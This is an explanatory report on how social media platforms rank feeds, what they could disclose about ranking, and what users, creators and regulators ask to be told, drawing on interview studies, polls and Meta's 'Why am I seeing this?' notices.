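# Transparency of social media feed ranking: what users ask to be told and why platforms resist

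## How a feed is ranked and what can be disclosed about it

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open a social media app. Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and most other large platforms, software now chooses and orders the posts for each user, a process called feed ranking. Ranking matters because few people read to the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

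Users want to know why they see particular posts, but platforms tell them little. DiResta and Kramer (2026) write in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that people on the big apps usually cannot inspect the priorities behind their feed or ask why a post appeared. Edelson (2025) writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that nearly everything except the finished feed is hidden from the public, and that what companies do publish suits specialists. The companies reply that they must protect trade secrets and users' privacy, and that people who know how ranking works will exploit it.

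Platforms rank a feed in a series of steps, with different people and software responsible for each, and a company can publish one step while keeping the next private. Users and platforms both tend to talk about "the algorithm" as if it were a single secret document.

### The steps of ranking

Ranking begins with a pool of candidate posts. Facebook uses one system to collect what a user's friends, followed pages and joined groups have shared, leaving out posts flagged for breaking its rules, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description last updated in June 2026. A separate system collects public posts from accounts the user does not follow, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Platforms mix the two kinds differently. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy report in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute that only half the pool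 for X's "For You" feed came from sources the user had opted to see.

The pool of posts is too large to score carefully, so a quick, rough model cuts it down first. On Facebook, about 500 posts remain. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, reports that a few hundred remain on Instagram each time the app requests posts. A post removed at this stage never reaches the final scoring, so an account of the final scoring can't explain why it is missing.

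Next, machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to engage with each remaining post. Engagement means the recorded actions users take on posts, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time. *From Features to Transformers* (2025), a paper by LinkedIn engineers, describes the company's baseline ranker, which estimates the chances of a like, a comment, a share, a vote, a click and a long pause over the post. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, Facebook runs more than 100 prediction models on thousands of signals, which are pieces of data used in a prediction, such as how many times in the past week the user has scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts.

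According to Narayanan, the models predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. These predictions are often wrong in individual cases, and he notes that on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. Platforms rely on engagement anyway because every post produces some immediately, while nobody can measure right away whether a post will make the user glad to have opened the app.

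The predictions then have to become one number per post. Engineers call the formula for this a value model, and on most platforms it is mainly a weighted sum, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) explains:

score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability of the action)

The platform multiplies the predicted chance of each action by a number called a ranking weight, then adds up the results for all the actions it predicts. The weight is negative for actions that signal annoyance. Instagram's feed uses this formula too, but a few of its predictions are amounts, such as expected seconds of viewing, and the working version also multiplies some groups of terms together.

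To see what the weights do, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10, and a tap on "not interested" −50. Post A is a joke from a comedy page the user follows, and Post B is a neighbour's question about a road closure.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
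| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "Not interested" | −50 | 0.002 | −0.10 | 0.001 | −0.05 |
| **Score** | | | **0.10** | | **0.30** |

Post B ranks first even though it is expected to get half as many likes as post A. If the platform raised the weight of a like from 1 to 6, with no change in the posts or the user, post A (the joke) would rank first, scoring 0.60 to post B's 0.55.

According to Narayanan's reconstruction from leaked documents and company statements, people set the weight for each type of interaction by hand when Facebook rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. Instagram now tunes its weights with an automated search that tests settings on live traffic and compares them on a few top-level metrics. Chen and colleagues describe sessions and daily active users as the core measures of whether people visit and come back. On a platform that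 works this way, people choose the metrics and the search determines the weights. A weight of 10 on replies would then mean only that this setting did well on the chosen metrics, and would not be evidence that anyone at the company thinks a reply is worth ten likes.

In addition to scoring posts, platforms apply rules against content they consider harmful or low in quality. Meta removes or down-ranks posts it predicts are objectionable, according to its *Explaining ranking*. Visibility filtering is the use of rules, separate from the ranking score, to hide a post or reduce its reach. These rules can apply at several stages, some as early as when the platform gathers candidate posts. A post hidden by such a rule stays hidden no matter how many replies the models predict it will get.

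In the last step, the platform assembles the feed, and a post's final place depends on more than its own score. If the user likes everything the comedy page puts out, the highest scores may all belong to that page, so platforms spread out authors and topics. Facebook makes consecutive posts from one page or group less likely, then mixes in recommended posts, then adds advertisements. Staff can also intervene. Leaked TikTok documents quoted by Edelson, Haugen and McCoy describe "heating", which means pushing chosen videos into feeds until they reach a set number of views.

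### What a platform could disclose

*A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) sorts the options into documentation, data, code and research. Understanding the disputes over feed ranking requires a finer division, because items within each group differ so much in what a reader can do with them.

The least a platform can disclose is that it ranks the feed. A user who learns this knows that a friend who seems to have gone quiet may still be posting, with the posts too far down for her to see. She still doesn't know how the feed ranks jokes against news of road closures.

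A platform can also state the goal of its ranking. Meta says that Facebook orders posts by predicting what the user will find "most valuable and relevant". That description would fit the feed whichever post came first. A goal becomes informative when the company says how it measures success. YouTube's aim of "valued watchtime", for example, combines a forecast of how long someone will watch with a judgement of how much they will value it. A user who knows the metric can tell what the company is trying to increase, but not which factors are used in the ranking.

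She needs the signals and predictions for that. Meta publishes many of them, most in everyday language, though one entry on its Facebook page is "an embedding to represent the viewer". An embedding is a series of numbers that a model has learned to use to represent a person, and people can't interpret it as they can "number of comments". In the example, a list of this kind would show her that likes, replies and "not interested" taps all count, but not whether a like has a weight of 1 or 6, so she couldn't work out the order of the two posts. Meta gives some indication of importance by sorting its prediction models into groups, with those it uses most at the top, but it lists the models within each group alphabetically.

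Ranking weights set how much each user action counts relative to the others. In the example, one reply counts as much as ten likes, and one "not interested" tap cancels out five replies. Some feeds show users these weights. MySky, which DiResta and Kramer present, is an independent feed for the social network Bluesky. Its settings panel has sliders for how much engagement and "constructive" content should count.

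But the weights alone do not determine anyone's feed, because the probabilities differ from person to person. Suppose a second user hardly ever replies, with a reply probability of 0.001 for post A and 0.003 for post B, and a "not interested" probability of 0.001 for both. If the chances of a like stay as before, post A scores 0.06 and post B 0.03, which reverses the first user's order even though the weights are the same. Stray and colleagues add that a high weight on some type of content does not mean that users see much of it, since that also depends on how much of it other people post.

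X has put the code of its ranking system on the public site GitHub, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A competent reader of such code can establish which steps run in which order, and whether there is a rule against repeated authors. The weights may be stored elsewhere, however, and without them a reader can see that each post gets a weighted sum but cannot calculate it. Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that when Twitter, as X was then called, released code in 2023, it had to publish the weights separately because engineers change them often and store them apart from the more stable code. Similarly, adding a term to Instagram's formula is a configuration change that goes live within hours.

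Model parameters are easy to confuse with ranking weights, partly because engineers often call both "weights". Parameters are learned by a prediction model in training, not set by hand. The model uses them to turn the signals about this user and this neighbour's question into a reply probability of 0.03. Reading the parameters explains little, but an outsider who also had the code, the ranking weights and the relevant data could rerun the ranking and see how changing one input affects it. Narayanan holds that platforms generally cannot publish trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy. He also thinks outsiders overrate code compared with data, because two models with different designs trained on the same data will behave more alike than two models with the same design trained on different data.

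A platform can show users the data it holds on them without showing it to anyone else. Facebook shows each person a list of interests that it automatically infers from their activity in the app, and lets them add or remove topics, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. Finding "comedy" on the list would help explain post A, but it would not tell the user how much the entry mattered or which clicks put it there. Stray and colleagues want platforms to explain which clicks led to the entry, too. Another reason to ask for the data is that platforms may use it for purposes other than recommending, and users arguably have a right to know about those, according to *Maximal Transparency for Online Recommender Systems*.

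A general explanation describes how ranking works for everyone, and it covers the goal, the signals, the weights and the code. Many users ask the narrower question of why they got a particular post. A post-level explanation answers that question, and it is faithful only if it names the factors that decided the ranking. In the example, Post B leads by 0.20. Its higher chance of a reply adds 0.20 to its lead and its lower risk of annoyance adds 0.05, while its lower chance of a like subtracts 0.05. "You see this first because we expect you may reply" would therefore be faithful. "You see this because you follow your neighbour" would be true but would not explain the ranking, since the user also follows the comedy page.

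Platforms could record this kind of breakdown while they rank posts. *PILOT* (2025) describes an experimental feed whose software writes a trace for each candidate post as it ranks, then bases its explanations on those traces instead of reconstructing a reason afterwards. This is easier than it would be for Facebook, because the experimental feed sorts at most 2,000 stored posts by rules and preferences that the user has set. In a commercial feed, the trace would show a predicted reply probability of 0.03, for example, but not how the model's parameters produced that number.

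An accurate explanation of why a post was shown can still be uninformative. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between Instagram's prediction that a viewer will like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking posts in general, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habit rather than the post. If a habitual liker saw the notice "we expect you to like this," it would be true but would explain almost nothing about why this post ranked above the others.

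The remaining item is the measured effects of ranking on users, which nobody can work out from the ranking system alone. The standard example is Facebook's 2018 change, whose stated goal was to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. According to Narayanan, the change gave more reach to content that provoked outrage and stoked division. Even someone who knew the weights as well as the public goal would have had to guess at this result.

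Outsiders can measure some effects of feed ranking. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You". This finding applies to the feed as a whole and does not identify the weight or model responsible, or explain why a particular post came first for one user.

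Platforms are much better placed than outsiders to find out how ranking affects behaviour. Instagram tests every new term of its formula in a live randomised experiment, so Meta already routinely measures how a change affects behaviour, at least on the metrics it tracks. Little of what platforms learn reaches the public. In 2023 Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform company had examined the effects of its own algorithms.

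### Three audiences

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen define transparency as being of something, for an audience and for a purpose. Transparency about feed ranking has three main audiences, and they need different items from the list.

Regulators and researchers ask about large numbers of people. They may want to know whether a high weight on replies fills feeds with arguments, or whether one group's posts reach fewer people than another's. An explanation of why one user saw one post is of little use to them unless they can collect thousands of such explanations. They need data on what people saw and, because many of their questions are about cause and effect, the chance to run experiments. They do not always need this information to be public. Stray and colleagues point out that a well-run audit, of the kind the EU's Digital Services Act provides for, could deliver most of the benefits of open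 code and user data while keeping both confidential. Objections to public disclosure therefore do not necessarily apply to disclosure to an auditor.

Creators, the people and organisations that post to reach an audience, have different questions about ranking than viewers do. The owner of the comedy page wants to know what the platform rewards and whether a filter has caught her. Her income may depend on it, since a ranking change that devalues one type of content can put a creator who makes it out of business. She has no use for one viewer's reply probability, and the viewer might object to her having it. If she knew the weights from the example, though, she would start ending her jokes with a question. The argument over gaming is mainly about whether this improves the feed or spoils it.

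Numbers about scores can also mislead a creator. In a simulation by Narayanan, a 10% cut in users' chance of seeing a post barely changed its total reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold, because each person who misses the post also fails to pass it on. A creator who learned the exact size of a penalty would still not know how much reach she had lost. If the platform says nothing, she cannot easily distinguish a penalty from bad luck, because reach varies so much anyway.

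Ordinary users have the least time to read about ranking, and they mostly want to know about their own feeds. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Meta announced short "system cards" for each part of its apps, along with lists of signals and predictions for readers who wanted more. Engineers get even more detail. Narayanan observes that companies discuss their ranking systems quite openly at technical conferences, but that the details that matter to engineers are not quite the ones that matter to users. A user could read the system cards, the lists and the Instagram engineers' paper in full and still not know why the post about a road closure appeared above the joke.

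## What users know about the ranking and what they ask to be told

Some social media users do not know that the platform ranks their feed, and others know but could not say how the ranking works. This does not prove that either group wants an explanation, since people use plenty of technology they do not understand. Researchers have measured what users know far more often than what they want to be told.

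### Knowing that the platform ranks

In the best-known study of awareness, *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the US population in gender, age, race and income. To avoid asking outright whether Facebook filtered the feed, they asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something publicly, and to say whether the post would appear in their own feeds. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) believed that every post by their friends and followed pages did. They assumed that they missed posts only by scrolling past them or not visiting often enough.

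The 62.5% is a poor estimate of how many Facebook users were unaware of the ranking in 2015. The 40 participants all lived near one university town, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The interviews are better evidence of how not knowing affects people.

The researchers showed each participant two columns: everything their friends had posted over the past week or less, and the posts that Facebook had put in the feed. Many who had not known about the filtering were astonished at the length of the full column. Eleven realized they had misjudged people. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and one participant had thought that a friend with family troubles had closed her account. Another said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person."

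Nineteen of the 40 participants, including some who already knew of the ranking, were annoyed or angry about what they had missed, especially posts by close friends and family. Nine thought Facebook should not choose posts for them at all. But 21 came to accept the filter during the study, because so much of what it left out was birthday greetings and likes between other people.

When the researchers let participants rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends between "rarely shown", "sometimes shown" and "mostly shown", but switched only 17% of a sample of posts between shown and hidden. Part of the gap may come from the scales, since three categories leave more room to disagree than two. Still, participants seem to have disagreed with Facebook more about people than about posts. That is hard to address in an explanation because Facebook ranks posts, so how often a user sees her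 brother depends on many separate scores that no single reason can explain.

Of the 15 participants who already knew about the ranking, only three had learned of it from other people or the news. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that Facebook had too much material to show all of it. Every participant who opened Facebook more than 20 times a day knew about the ranking, but those who had held an account for longer were no more likely to know.

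All 15 also posted, and some had guessed at the ranking because their own posts got uneven responses. Fewer people may now find out that way. For *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), the British regulator Ofcom surveyed 7,533 UK adults in late 2025. Posting on social media had dropped from 61% to 49%, according to the publishers' association Digital Content Next.

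Two to six months after the interviews, 30 of the participants in Illinois answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one had begun to manage what they saw, for instance by liking posts more selectively or by switching to the newest-first setting. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One participant had left Facebook because, she wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to." The study had no comparison group, and the ten people who didn't reply may have felt differently.

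Newer studies have measured awareness in other ways. In a knowledge test described by Nieman Lab, 70.5% of Twitter users and 54% of non-users knew that algorithms determine which news stories appear on Facebook. The Lisbon Council (2026), a think tank, reports on a 2025 survey by the consumer group Euroconsumers, in which 42% of 3,351 people aged 12 to 17 in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain said they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds.

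Users who don't notice the ranking may still know about it. A 15-year-old may be well aware that TikTok picks her videos and give it no thought while she watches them. In 2015, most of the participants mistakenly believed that the feed contained everything their friends had posted. Fewer people probably believe that now that feeds are full of strangers, though other mistakes may have taken its place.

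### Understanding how the ranking works

In mid-2018, the Pew Research Center asked American Facebook users whether they understood why certain posts but not others appeared in their feeds. Pew's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* reports that 53% said they did not, including 20% who said they did not understand it at all well. Among users aged 18 to 29, 59% said they had a good understanding, compared with 38% of those aged 50 or over. Nieman Lab later reported the 53% figure as more than 70%.

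These are people's opinions of their own understanding, which can be too high or too low. Someone who believed that she saw every post by her friends could have sincerely told Pew that she understood the feed perfectly well. One of the better-informed participants in Illinois had about 900 friends and felt that only about 30 of them ever appeared in the feed. This person said, "I know that there's something going on," but didn't know what, and Pew would have counted that as not understanding.

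The newest comparable figure comes from *Forced Feed* (2026), a report by Cybersmile, a charity that campaigns against online abuse. The polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in Britain for the report in October 2025, and 40% said they did not understand how algorithms work on social media. The country, the platforms and the question all differ from Pew's, so the lower figure does not show that understanding has improved since 2018. In Ofcom's survey, 89% of adults knew that companies collect data about them online, but only 31% could identify how. That result concerns data collection, not ranking, but it shows that many people can know about a practice without knowing how it works.

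Users who don't know how the ranking works form their own beliefs about it, called folk theories, from experience and hearsay. Eslami and colleagues had heard many of these in their interviews and left them for later work. Their 2016 follow-up, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, describes ten folk theories from 40 Facebook users.

Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* lists a range of beliefs about the ranking. Some users thought that the more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. Some thought that Facebook spreads popular posts further, or prefers your own photo to one you have shared from another page. Others believed that a new friend gets extra exposure, that members of the same rugby group see more of each other, or that Facebook picks about a fifth of a friend's posts at random. The researchers gave the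 name "Eye of Providence" to the belief that Facebook perceives everything about its users and that they can never know how.

Several of these guesses, such as the ones about past interactions and popular posts, are close to how Facebook now describes its ranking, though the random fifth is not. None of the users could work out from experience how much each factor counted.

When the researchers asked participants how they would change their feeds, people drew on only two of the theories: interacting more with the friends they wanted to see, and using the settings. Eight of the 40 could not think of any way to do it. One woman, asked how she would get Facebook to show her a story by her cousin, said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" She was asking for instructions, which a platform could give her without explaining how the ranking works.

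People can benefit from a wrong theory of how a system works. Quartz describes a 1986 study of home thermostats in which some people wrongly believed that a higher setting lets more heat flow, like opening a tap. Some of them used less energy than people who understood the thermostat correctly. A household can at least check its energy use on a bill. A user who stops liking a cousin's posts in order to see fewer of them cannot easily tell whether it worked, because she does not know what the feed would otherwise have contained.

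Folk theories also appear in samples much larger than the 40 people in Illinois. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected the metaphors that 3,375 people used for the Facebook and Twitter feeds. They used a second sample of 1,547 people to group the metaphors statistically into underlying theories, then repeated the grouping with another 1,597.

Better knowledge does not reliably make people more likely to act, either. *When knowing more means doing less*, a survey of young US adults, found that those who knew more about algorithms worried more about misinformation and about feeds that repeat their own views, yet were less likely to do anything about it. The survey can't establish that knowledge caused the inaction, but it counts against the assumption that people who understand ranking will press platforms about it.

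### What people ask in their own words

Focus groups and interviews are the best way to learn what people wonder about before a survey prompts them. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University held 13 focus groups with news readers aged 18 to 65 in Bowling Green, Kentucky; Elkhart, Indiana; New York; and San Francisco. The moderators avoided the word "algorithm", according to the center's account in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, CJR's *Study* (2017). Participants used the word in only four of the groups, but they repeatedly discussed how platforms choose posts in other terms.

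One of the younger men in Bowling Green realised during the discussion that Instagram no longer showed him pictures in chronological order. He wanted to know why the app thought he was more likely to like one person's pictures than another's. He was asking for a comparison, like the one between the joke and the neighbour's post about a road closure. A list of signals would not answer his question, because the same signals apply to both people and he would need to know which ones made the difference.

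A woman in Elkhart had gone to Facebook for both sides of a story, but learned that it sent her more of whatever she clicked on. She felt that the company was "giving me sugar when I was really looking for more" and said she was very mad at Mark Zuckerberg. She understood the mechanism, at least in outline, and that understanding had made her angry because she objected to the goal of the ranking.

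Other participants thought there was little to explain. One in Elkhart reasoned that people choose whom to follow, so "it's up to me what I see." A New Yorker insisted that friends, not Facebook, control the news feed. Friends do supply many of the candidate posts, but Facebook decides which ones users see. Another participant thought that users' votes alone decide what rises on Reddit, the discussion site, although Reddit's technology chief had indicated that the scores involve much more than upvotes minus downvotes.

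CJR comments that people who underestimate algorithms "arguably need to know more". That may be true, but it is the researchers' judgement, and the participants had not asked to be told more.

According to the study, several people had abandoned a platform over a lack of transparency. Leaving a platform is harder than complaining about it, so it deserves more weight. The participant who described his reasons at greatest length had left Reddit for 4chan, a loosely moderated message board, after Reddit changed its front-page ranking and removed more offensive material. He saw the changes as an attempt to suppress right-wing views. A New Yorker had stopped getting news from Facebook for fear of "spiraling down" into a narrow view of the world. Secrecy fed both users' suspicions, but a full explanation might not have kept either of them. If Reddit had published its rules and they had confirmed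 the first man's suspicion, he would presumably have left sooner.

In *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) interviewed 30 people who spent at least two hours a day on Facebook and asked them directly about explanations. Most wanted an explanation mainly when they saw something unfamiliar. One complained of content unrelated to anything they had searched for on the site. Another had watched a slightly adult video and wanted the company to explain why Facebook then kept recommending similar ones. The interviewers heard that such posts are especially uncomfortable when friends or family are nearby.

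Participants' other big worry was their data. They described seeing things on Facebook that they had looked for only on Google, or had only talked about with a friend, and some suspected Facebook of stealing their information. They hoped an explanation would cover what data the company had collected and how it used the data.

Participants wanted short explanations without technical language, and some wanted them only on request. One drafted an example saying that Facebook recommends a group because the user belongs to a similar one and the two share eight members. A notice like that is easy to read, but users who see only the notice can't tell whether it gives the real reason for the group's rank. The shared members may have had little to do with it, just as following a neighbour did not explain why her post came first.

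The interviews are a weak guide to users in general. Twenty-seven of the 30 participants were aged 18 to 30, most were students, and all volunteered after seeing an invitation in a social media group or page. The paper doesn't report how many people held each view. Several of the quoted complaints are about advertisements, which a separate system chooses on most platforms. The paper cites web pages accessed in November 2022, so the interviews may be several years old. The interviewers also gave examples from shopping and film sites, including labels such as "frequently watched movies", before asking what a good explanation would look like. This probably made participants more likely to ask for short labels.

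Some participants told the interviewers that they had never used a feed that came with explanations of its ranking and could not predict how they would react. One participant thought that choosy people would like explanations and that everyone else might find them boring.

The concern about data has stronger support, because a large survey found a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* describes a 2018 survey that asked US social media users which uses of their data they would accept. It reports that 75% accepted recommendations of local events, 57% accepted suggestions of people to befriend, and only 52% accepted advertisements. A substantial majority rejected messages from political campaigns. For many people, then, a list of the data a platform holds would omit what matters most, which is how the platform uses each item.

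In the same Pew survey, 78 per cent of users found it unacceptable for a platform to change the look and feel of its site for some users and not for others. Platforms do this constantly, as Instagram does when it tests changes to its formula. Platforms therefore risk objections if they fully explain their ranking, because they would have to mention experiments similar to what most users found unacceptable.

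### Creators and their missing audience

People who post want to know why some of their posts reach fewer people than others. In the 2015 interviews by Eslami and colleagues, all seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group knew about the ranking. Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached, and they could see that some posts reached far more people than others. One had "always been suspicious" about how Facebook decided who saw what. The reach figures had raised this question but didn't explain why some people hadn't seen a post.

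Creators fill the gap with folk theories. One user in the follow-up study believed that plain text reaches the most people and that Facebook shows a post to fewer people if it has a photo or video. Others liked or commented on their own posts to get them into more feeds. The 2015 paper also mentions teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook ranked commercial words higher. If such a belief is false, a creator may drop photos or add brand names without reaching more people, and has no reliable way to find out.

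For someone who posts only to friends, knowing that the feed is ranked can be enough. One participant had taken it personally when hardly anyone replied, but felt "less snubbed" after learning in the study that not everyone saw every post. A page owner whose income depends on her reach also needs to know why a post did poorly, whether because of a filter, a change in the ranking weights, or people not liking it.

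The interviews are weak evidence that professional creators want this information, although it is easy to see why they would. The interviews cover only a handful of page managers in one part of Illinois, and nothing in the study suggests that any of them made a living from their pages. All of them used Facebook when its feed came mainly from friends and followed pages. Creators' reach depends even more on the ranking in an app that recommends mostly strangers' posts, so the information has probably become more important to them since.

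### Polls on disclosure

The poll question closest to the subject comes from Cybersmile's UK survey, in which 69% agreed that they "would like to have more insight into how the algorithm decides" what they see. Only 40% said they did not understand algorithms, so at least 29% of the sample wanted more insight without having said that they lacked understanding.

With 2,000 respondents, the random error is about two percentage points, but the wording is a bigger problem. Respondents heard a statement and said how far they agreed with it, and in surveys of this type some people agree with almost anything. The statement also doesn't specify what they want insight into, and it came right after one about whether they felt in control of their feeds. A charity that wanted to show demand for transparency commissioned the survey. The report also gives two different figures for the share of people who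 use social media every day, 53% and 58%, which casts doubt on its accuracy.

In an April 2023 poll by Issue One (2023), an American group that campaigns for political reform, 68% of respondents supported legislation that would require platforms to make their products and algorithms available for independent review. Support was 72% among Republicans and 64% among Democrats. Respondents could support this without wanting anything published, since an audit can stay confidential.

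Other polls combine transparency with more popular causes. A press release from Issue One said that 8 in 10 people wanted more done to increase transparency, ensure privacy and protect children, but a parent who cares only about protecting children would agree with that. *Trois Français sur quatre appellent à de nouvelles sanctions contre X* (2026), published by the campaign coalition People vs. Big Tech, reports a YouGov poll in which 60% to 78% of respondents in five EU countries wanted new measures against X if it failed to remedy breaches of data protection and transparency law. The question presented the breaches as fact and combined two kinds of law, and transparency law covers much besides ranking.

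Wording can matter even more when the subject is government. Change Research (2026) surveyed 1,991 US adults in November and December 2025 and found that a majority opposed government oversight of social media platforms. The youngest adults were the most opposed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2026 found that 61% favoured stronger oversight, as did 62% of Republicans, according to The Next Web's *61% of Americans favour stronger social media oversight, poll finds*. Opinion may have shifted in the nine months between the polls, but a difference this large more likely comes from how the pollsters framed the question. Neither result is much evidence of what people think about a duty to explain ranking, which they could see as a burden on business or as a consumer right depending on who describes it.

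In some polls, people choose between priorities, so they have to compare them. The European Commission surveyed 25,904 EU citizens online in June 2026, according to the Italian news agency AgenSIR (2026). The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reports that when asked how to tackle false or misleading information, 44% chose tougher sanctions for illegal content and 40% chose stronger rules for platforms. After these, AgenSIR lists labels on AI-generated content, a minimum age for social media, and money for media literacy and fact-checking. "Stronger rules for platforms" might include explaining the ranking, but the people who chose it didn't necessarily have that in mind.

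In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found 85% support for requiring parental consent before minors open an account, and 78% each for age checks and for limits on minors' time. The Social Science Research Council's *Social Media Survey 2025* (2025) reports that a 2025 survey on social media in Eurobarometer, the EU's series of opinion polls, asked about news habits, disinformation, influencers and political content. Pollsters write the options, so the absence of ranking from these results may reflect the interests of governments and researchers more than those of the public. The polls show very broad support for protecting children, but support for disclosing how feeds are ranked has not had a comparable test.

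Broader polls on AI are a poor guide to what users want to know about feed ranking. According to TechRound, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found strong support for transparency reports and that 91% of people think AI systems must treat people fairly. Feed ranking is one such system, but a respondent who is thinking of loan decisions or medical tests has good reason to demand transparency there and may not care why one post ranked above another.

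### What a yes is worth

Cybersmile's respondents could say they wanted more insight without having to read anything, give up a feature or accept more spam. A better question would include a trade-off. English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026), researchers at YouGov who drew on polls of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, asked such questions about other kinds of technology policy. In Great Britain, 78% said governments should regulate AI effectively even if that slowed its development, as did 55% in Romania, where support was lowest. Among Britons, 75% also favoured enforcing rules on large technology companies at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, while 9% preferred a lighter approach.

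So people can still support regulation when told of a drawback. But these drawbacks would affect an industry or foreign relations, not the respondents' own daily lives. An equivalent question about feeds would be whether platforms should explain their ranking even if spammers could then exploit it, or even if users had to see an extra notice under every post. The second version matters because several of the people Haque and colleagues interviewed worried about getting too much information.

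Users' behavior is another check on what they say, though the figures vary widely. Pew Research Center found that in 2018 only around a third of US Facebook users had ever tried to influence what their feed showed them. Among those who thought users had no control over it, the share was 24%. In Cybersmile's survey, half had acted to change their feeds after seeing something harmful or unwanted. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports that the marketing consultancy MTM put the share at 94% of regular users, but MTM sells advice about audiences and has an interest in making them sound discerning. All of these actions are attempts to change the feed, and a person can unfollow an account without wanting to know how the feed is ranked.

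Heavy use of a platform is weak evidence that people are content with how it ranks posts, though it is sometimes cited as proof that they do not mind the secrecy. Users stay because their friends are there, and few large rivals would give them a better explanation of the ranking. In Germany, pollytix's *Große Sorgen, hohe Erwartungen an Politik und Europa* (2026) found that many people are concerned about platforms such as TikTok, X and Instagram and still use them intensively. Aaj TV's *Most Americans back tougher social media rules, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* reports that 70% of the 4,505 US adults polled said their time on social media was fun, and 35% said it stressed them.

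The small interview studies show which questions occur to people but not how many people have them, while polls measure how common a view is but mostly cover questions the pollster thought of. The list below therefore gives more weight to questions that people raised unprompted than to agreement with a prepared statement, and is ordered from the strongest evidence to the weakest. None of the users quoted in these studies asked for ranking weights or code (last row), which may surprise readers who follow the public debate.

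| What users ask | What would answer it | Evidence that users ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Why do I see this person's posts and not that person's? | A comparison of the factors that separated them | Fairly good. People raised it themselves in the interviews by Eslami and colleagues and in the focus groups that CJR describes. Nobody has counted how many share it. |
| How does the platform decide what I see? | A general explanation | Wide but shallow. Cybersmile found 69% agreement with a vague statement. |
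| What do you know about me, and what do you use it for? | The user's own data, with its source and purpose | Moderate. It recurs in the interviews by Haque and colleagues, and Pew's 2018 survey confirms that the purpose matters to people. |
| Why did this unfamiliar or unwelcome post appear? | A post-level explanation | Moderate. It is a main theme of the same 30 interviews, mostly with students whom the researchers had prompted with examples. |
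| What can I do to change my feed? | Instructions and working settings | Moderate for wanting control, which 65% did in Cybersmile's survey. Weak for wanting an explanation as the means to it. |
| Why did my post reach so few people? | The cause of a fall in reach, including any visibility filtering | Weak. It rests on a few page managers and other Facebook users. |
| Is the platform suppressing views like mine? | An audit across many accounts | Weak. One former Reddit user made the charge at length. |
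| What are the ranking weights, and may I see the code? | Publication | None from ordinary users. The nearest is the 68% support for independent review in Issue One's poll. |

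## What "Why am I seeing this?" notices tell users

People who raised the subject themselves wanted to know why they saw one person's posts and not another's. The closest thing to an answer on the big platforms is a notice that users can open from a post's menu. They tap a line such as "Why am I seeing this?" and get a short list of reasons.

### The notices on six platforms

Facebook launched these notices for ads in 2014 and for ordinary posts in March 2019. *Why Am I Seeing This?* (Sethuraman, 2019) described the notice for ordinary posts as the company's first attempt to put information about ranking into the app itself. The notice, opened from the drop-down menu at the top right of a post, first gave the user's connection to the post, such as having joined the group it came from. It then listed what generally has the most influence on the order of posts: how often the user interacts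 with that person, page or group, how often they interact with that type of post, and how popular the posts are from accounts they follow. Shortcuts let users unfollow the account, move it to the top of their feed or change their settings. People in Facebook's own research had said that information about the ranking was not enough without a way to act on it.

Only part of this explains why a user sees a particular post. "You joined this group" explains how the post became a candidate for the feed, but not why it ranked above hundreds of other candidates. The three general factors are the same for everyone, although Facebook illustrated them with examples of people's interactions.

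By February 2022 Instagram was testing a similar notice on posts from followed accounts, according to Meta. In June 2023 Meta announced that it would extend the notices to Instagram's Explore page and to Reels, the short videos on Facebook and Instagram. At that point the notices covered all ads but only "some" feed posts.

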